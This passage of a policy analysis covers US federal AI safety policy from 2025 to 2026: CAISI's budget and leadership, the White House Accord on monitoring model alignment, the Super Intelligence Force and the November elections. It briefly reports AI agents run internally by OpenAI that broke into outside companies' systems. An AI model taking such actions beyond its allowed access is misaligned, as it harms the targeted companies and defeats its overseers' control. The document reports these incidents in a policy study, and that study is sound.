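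The Action Plan of July 2025 supported testing more than the speeches had. It opened by describing "a race to achieve global dominance", but it also had a section on evaluating frontier models. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) quotes its concession that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The plan called for CAISI to examine frontier models for such risks together with their developers. It also called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, so work relevant to alignment stayed on the government's agenda. But the plan had no legal force, and Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, noted that it relied on existing authority.

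| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Power over releases | None | None |
| Agreements with developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Both of these, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Main concern | Safety risks in general | "Demonstrable" security risks, foreign models, competition |
| Budget | Up to $10 million in 2024 | $10 million a year |
| Permanent leadership | One director, who left in February 2025 | Two directors gone between April and July 2026, none since |

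The centre's budget was small under both names. Staff numbers are harder to compare, though Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes the centre as "tiny" and mentions departures. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

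The disorder of 2026 probably did more harm to the government's ability to recognise a dangerous model than the new mission of 2025 did. CAISI's access to developers grew in May 2026, but within months it had lost its director and stopped publishing results. The centre is also easy to change again, because it exists by decision of the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. By November the centre had instead been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence".

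### The administration's reasons and the critics' reply

The administration's main reason for pursuing AI dominance is competition with China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has been Trump's chief AI official since October 2026. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the dangers, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). This is a good argument about dangers from an adversary, but it is much weaker for a misaligned American model, because being first doesn't make the model do what its developer intended. A lead could allow time for safety research, but only if somebody is willing to give up part of the lead to do it.

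The December order also argues that fifty sets of state rules would be hard to follow, "particularly for start-ups", and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might even force models to give false answers. The complaint about a patchwork is reasonable for laws that affect thousands of ordinary businesses, but it applies poorly to frontier safety laws, because only a few states have them, they resemble each other, and they spare most start-ups.

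Officials also distrusted the people asking for safety rules. Trump described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Vance said in Paris that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That suspicion is reasonable, but it should also make officials want better testers of their own, who could check a company's claims without having to trust its motives.

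Critics of the turn first objected to the change of purpose. Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because he promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop standards from limiting innovators. By 2026 the government was reviewing models again, and critics complained about secrecy instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" when the White House withheld its testing framework in August. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress couldn't write good rules for frontier AI without seeing the framework.

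### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

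In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee these steps. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the first promise as covering the "capabilities and alignment" of models "during training and deployment". That promise applies before release and is broader than CAISI's task list, which doesn't mention alignment. The signatories accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

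Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method. More importantly, the promises set no level of risk at which a developer must delay a model. If the developer of Larch signed, an auditor would check whether its monitoring worked, and the developer would have to fix any problems found. But the developer could still decide for itself that an inconclusive biology trial was not a problem.

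On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions this report alongside Trump's vow that day not to "stifle" AI. If the report is right, an internal team is not enough, and the accord's board committee would be useful only if its members were willing to overrule the executives. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

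Implementation has been slow. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after meeting administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January as well.

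### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced on 4 October that Clayton would lead a Super Intelligence Force. The force is a panel of officials, although Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military. Its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

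The panel has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the panel had adopted its charter, so the report should be due around mid-February 2027. The panel will also review how the government learns about breaches and hacks, and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". That wording discourages it from asking for a new power to stop models, though its wider brief leaves some room to do so.

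Its first message to developers was sterner than the accord. It told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No federal AI law backs that warning, but Ferguson's agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic the same month.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate cases about AI misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also takes over an AI task force that the Attorney General announced in January, apparently the one meant to sue US states. Trump has argued that law enforcement can deal with people who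 misuse AI. Prosecutors would have more trouble with a misaligned model, because there may be no human who intended the crime.

### The November elections

In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027. Crowell & Moring report that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The poll is weak evidence of a mandate to block models, because voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of rogue AI would both have given that answer.

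Trump can veto the new majority's bills but not its subpoenas, so committees can still demand internal test results from companies and question their executives under oath. According to Lau and colleagues, the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want investigated include companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Congress may therefore learn much more about unverified models in 2027 without gaining any new power over them. The investigations could also be spread across several committees, since some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a single panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

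The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. More than two dozen members have joined a cross-party AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate AI malfunctions. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they took full control of six more state governments. More states may therefore pass the kind of laws Trump's December order was meant to discourage.

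### Intervening without rules

In June 2025 Lutnick said national security standards would no longer limit innovators. A year later he signed the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for national security reasons. The government also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit access to other models that year. These actions show that the administration was willing to restrict AI companies.

The administration has resisted rules that bind everyone in advance more consistently than it has resisted burdens on industry, so concern about those burdens doesn't explain the pattern either. It imposed an 18-day shutdown, which costs a developer far more than publishing a safety report, yet it attacked state laws that require such reports. An export letter, a private request and a voluntary accord all let officials decide case by case, whereas a licensing law would specify when they must act and let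 a developer hold them to it.

The administration's position probably shifted partly because the models changed. Most of the 2025 statements came before Mythos, and officials may have become more worried once a model could find and exploit serious software flaws. But Trump still spoke against guardrails in September 2026, after the break-ins, so officials seem to have changed their minds about particular models with strong hacking abilities, not about regulation in general.

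The administration issued the Fable 5 order within about a day of hearing about the bypass, but more than two months passed between the Hugging Face break-in and the voluntary accord. This may mean that officials are more willing to act on misuse than on misalignment. The two cases aren't fully comparable, though, because OpenAI was running the agents involved in the break-in internally and had already moved to contain them.

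Under the policy set in 2025, officials decide case by case whether to act, and nobody is required to read a system card or ask what it means when a developer cannot rule out a risk. A model with inconclusive test results goes on sale unless an official makes an exception.
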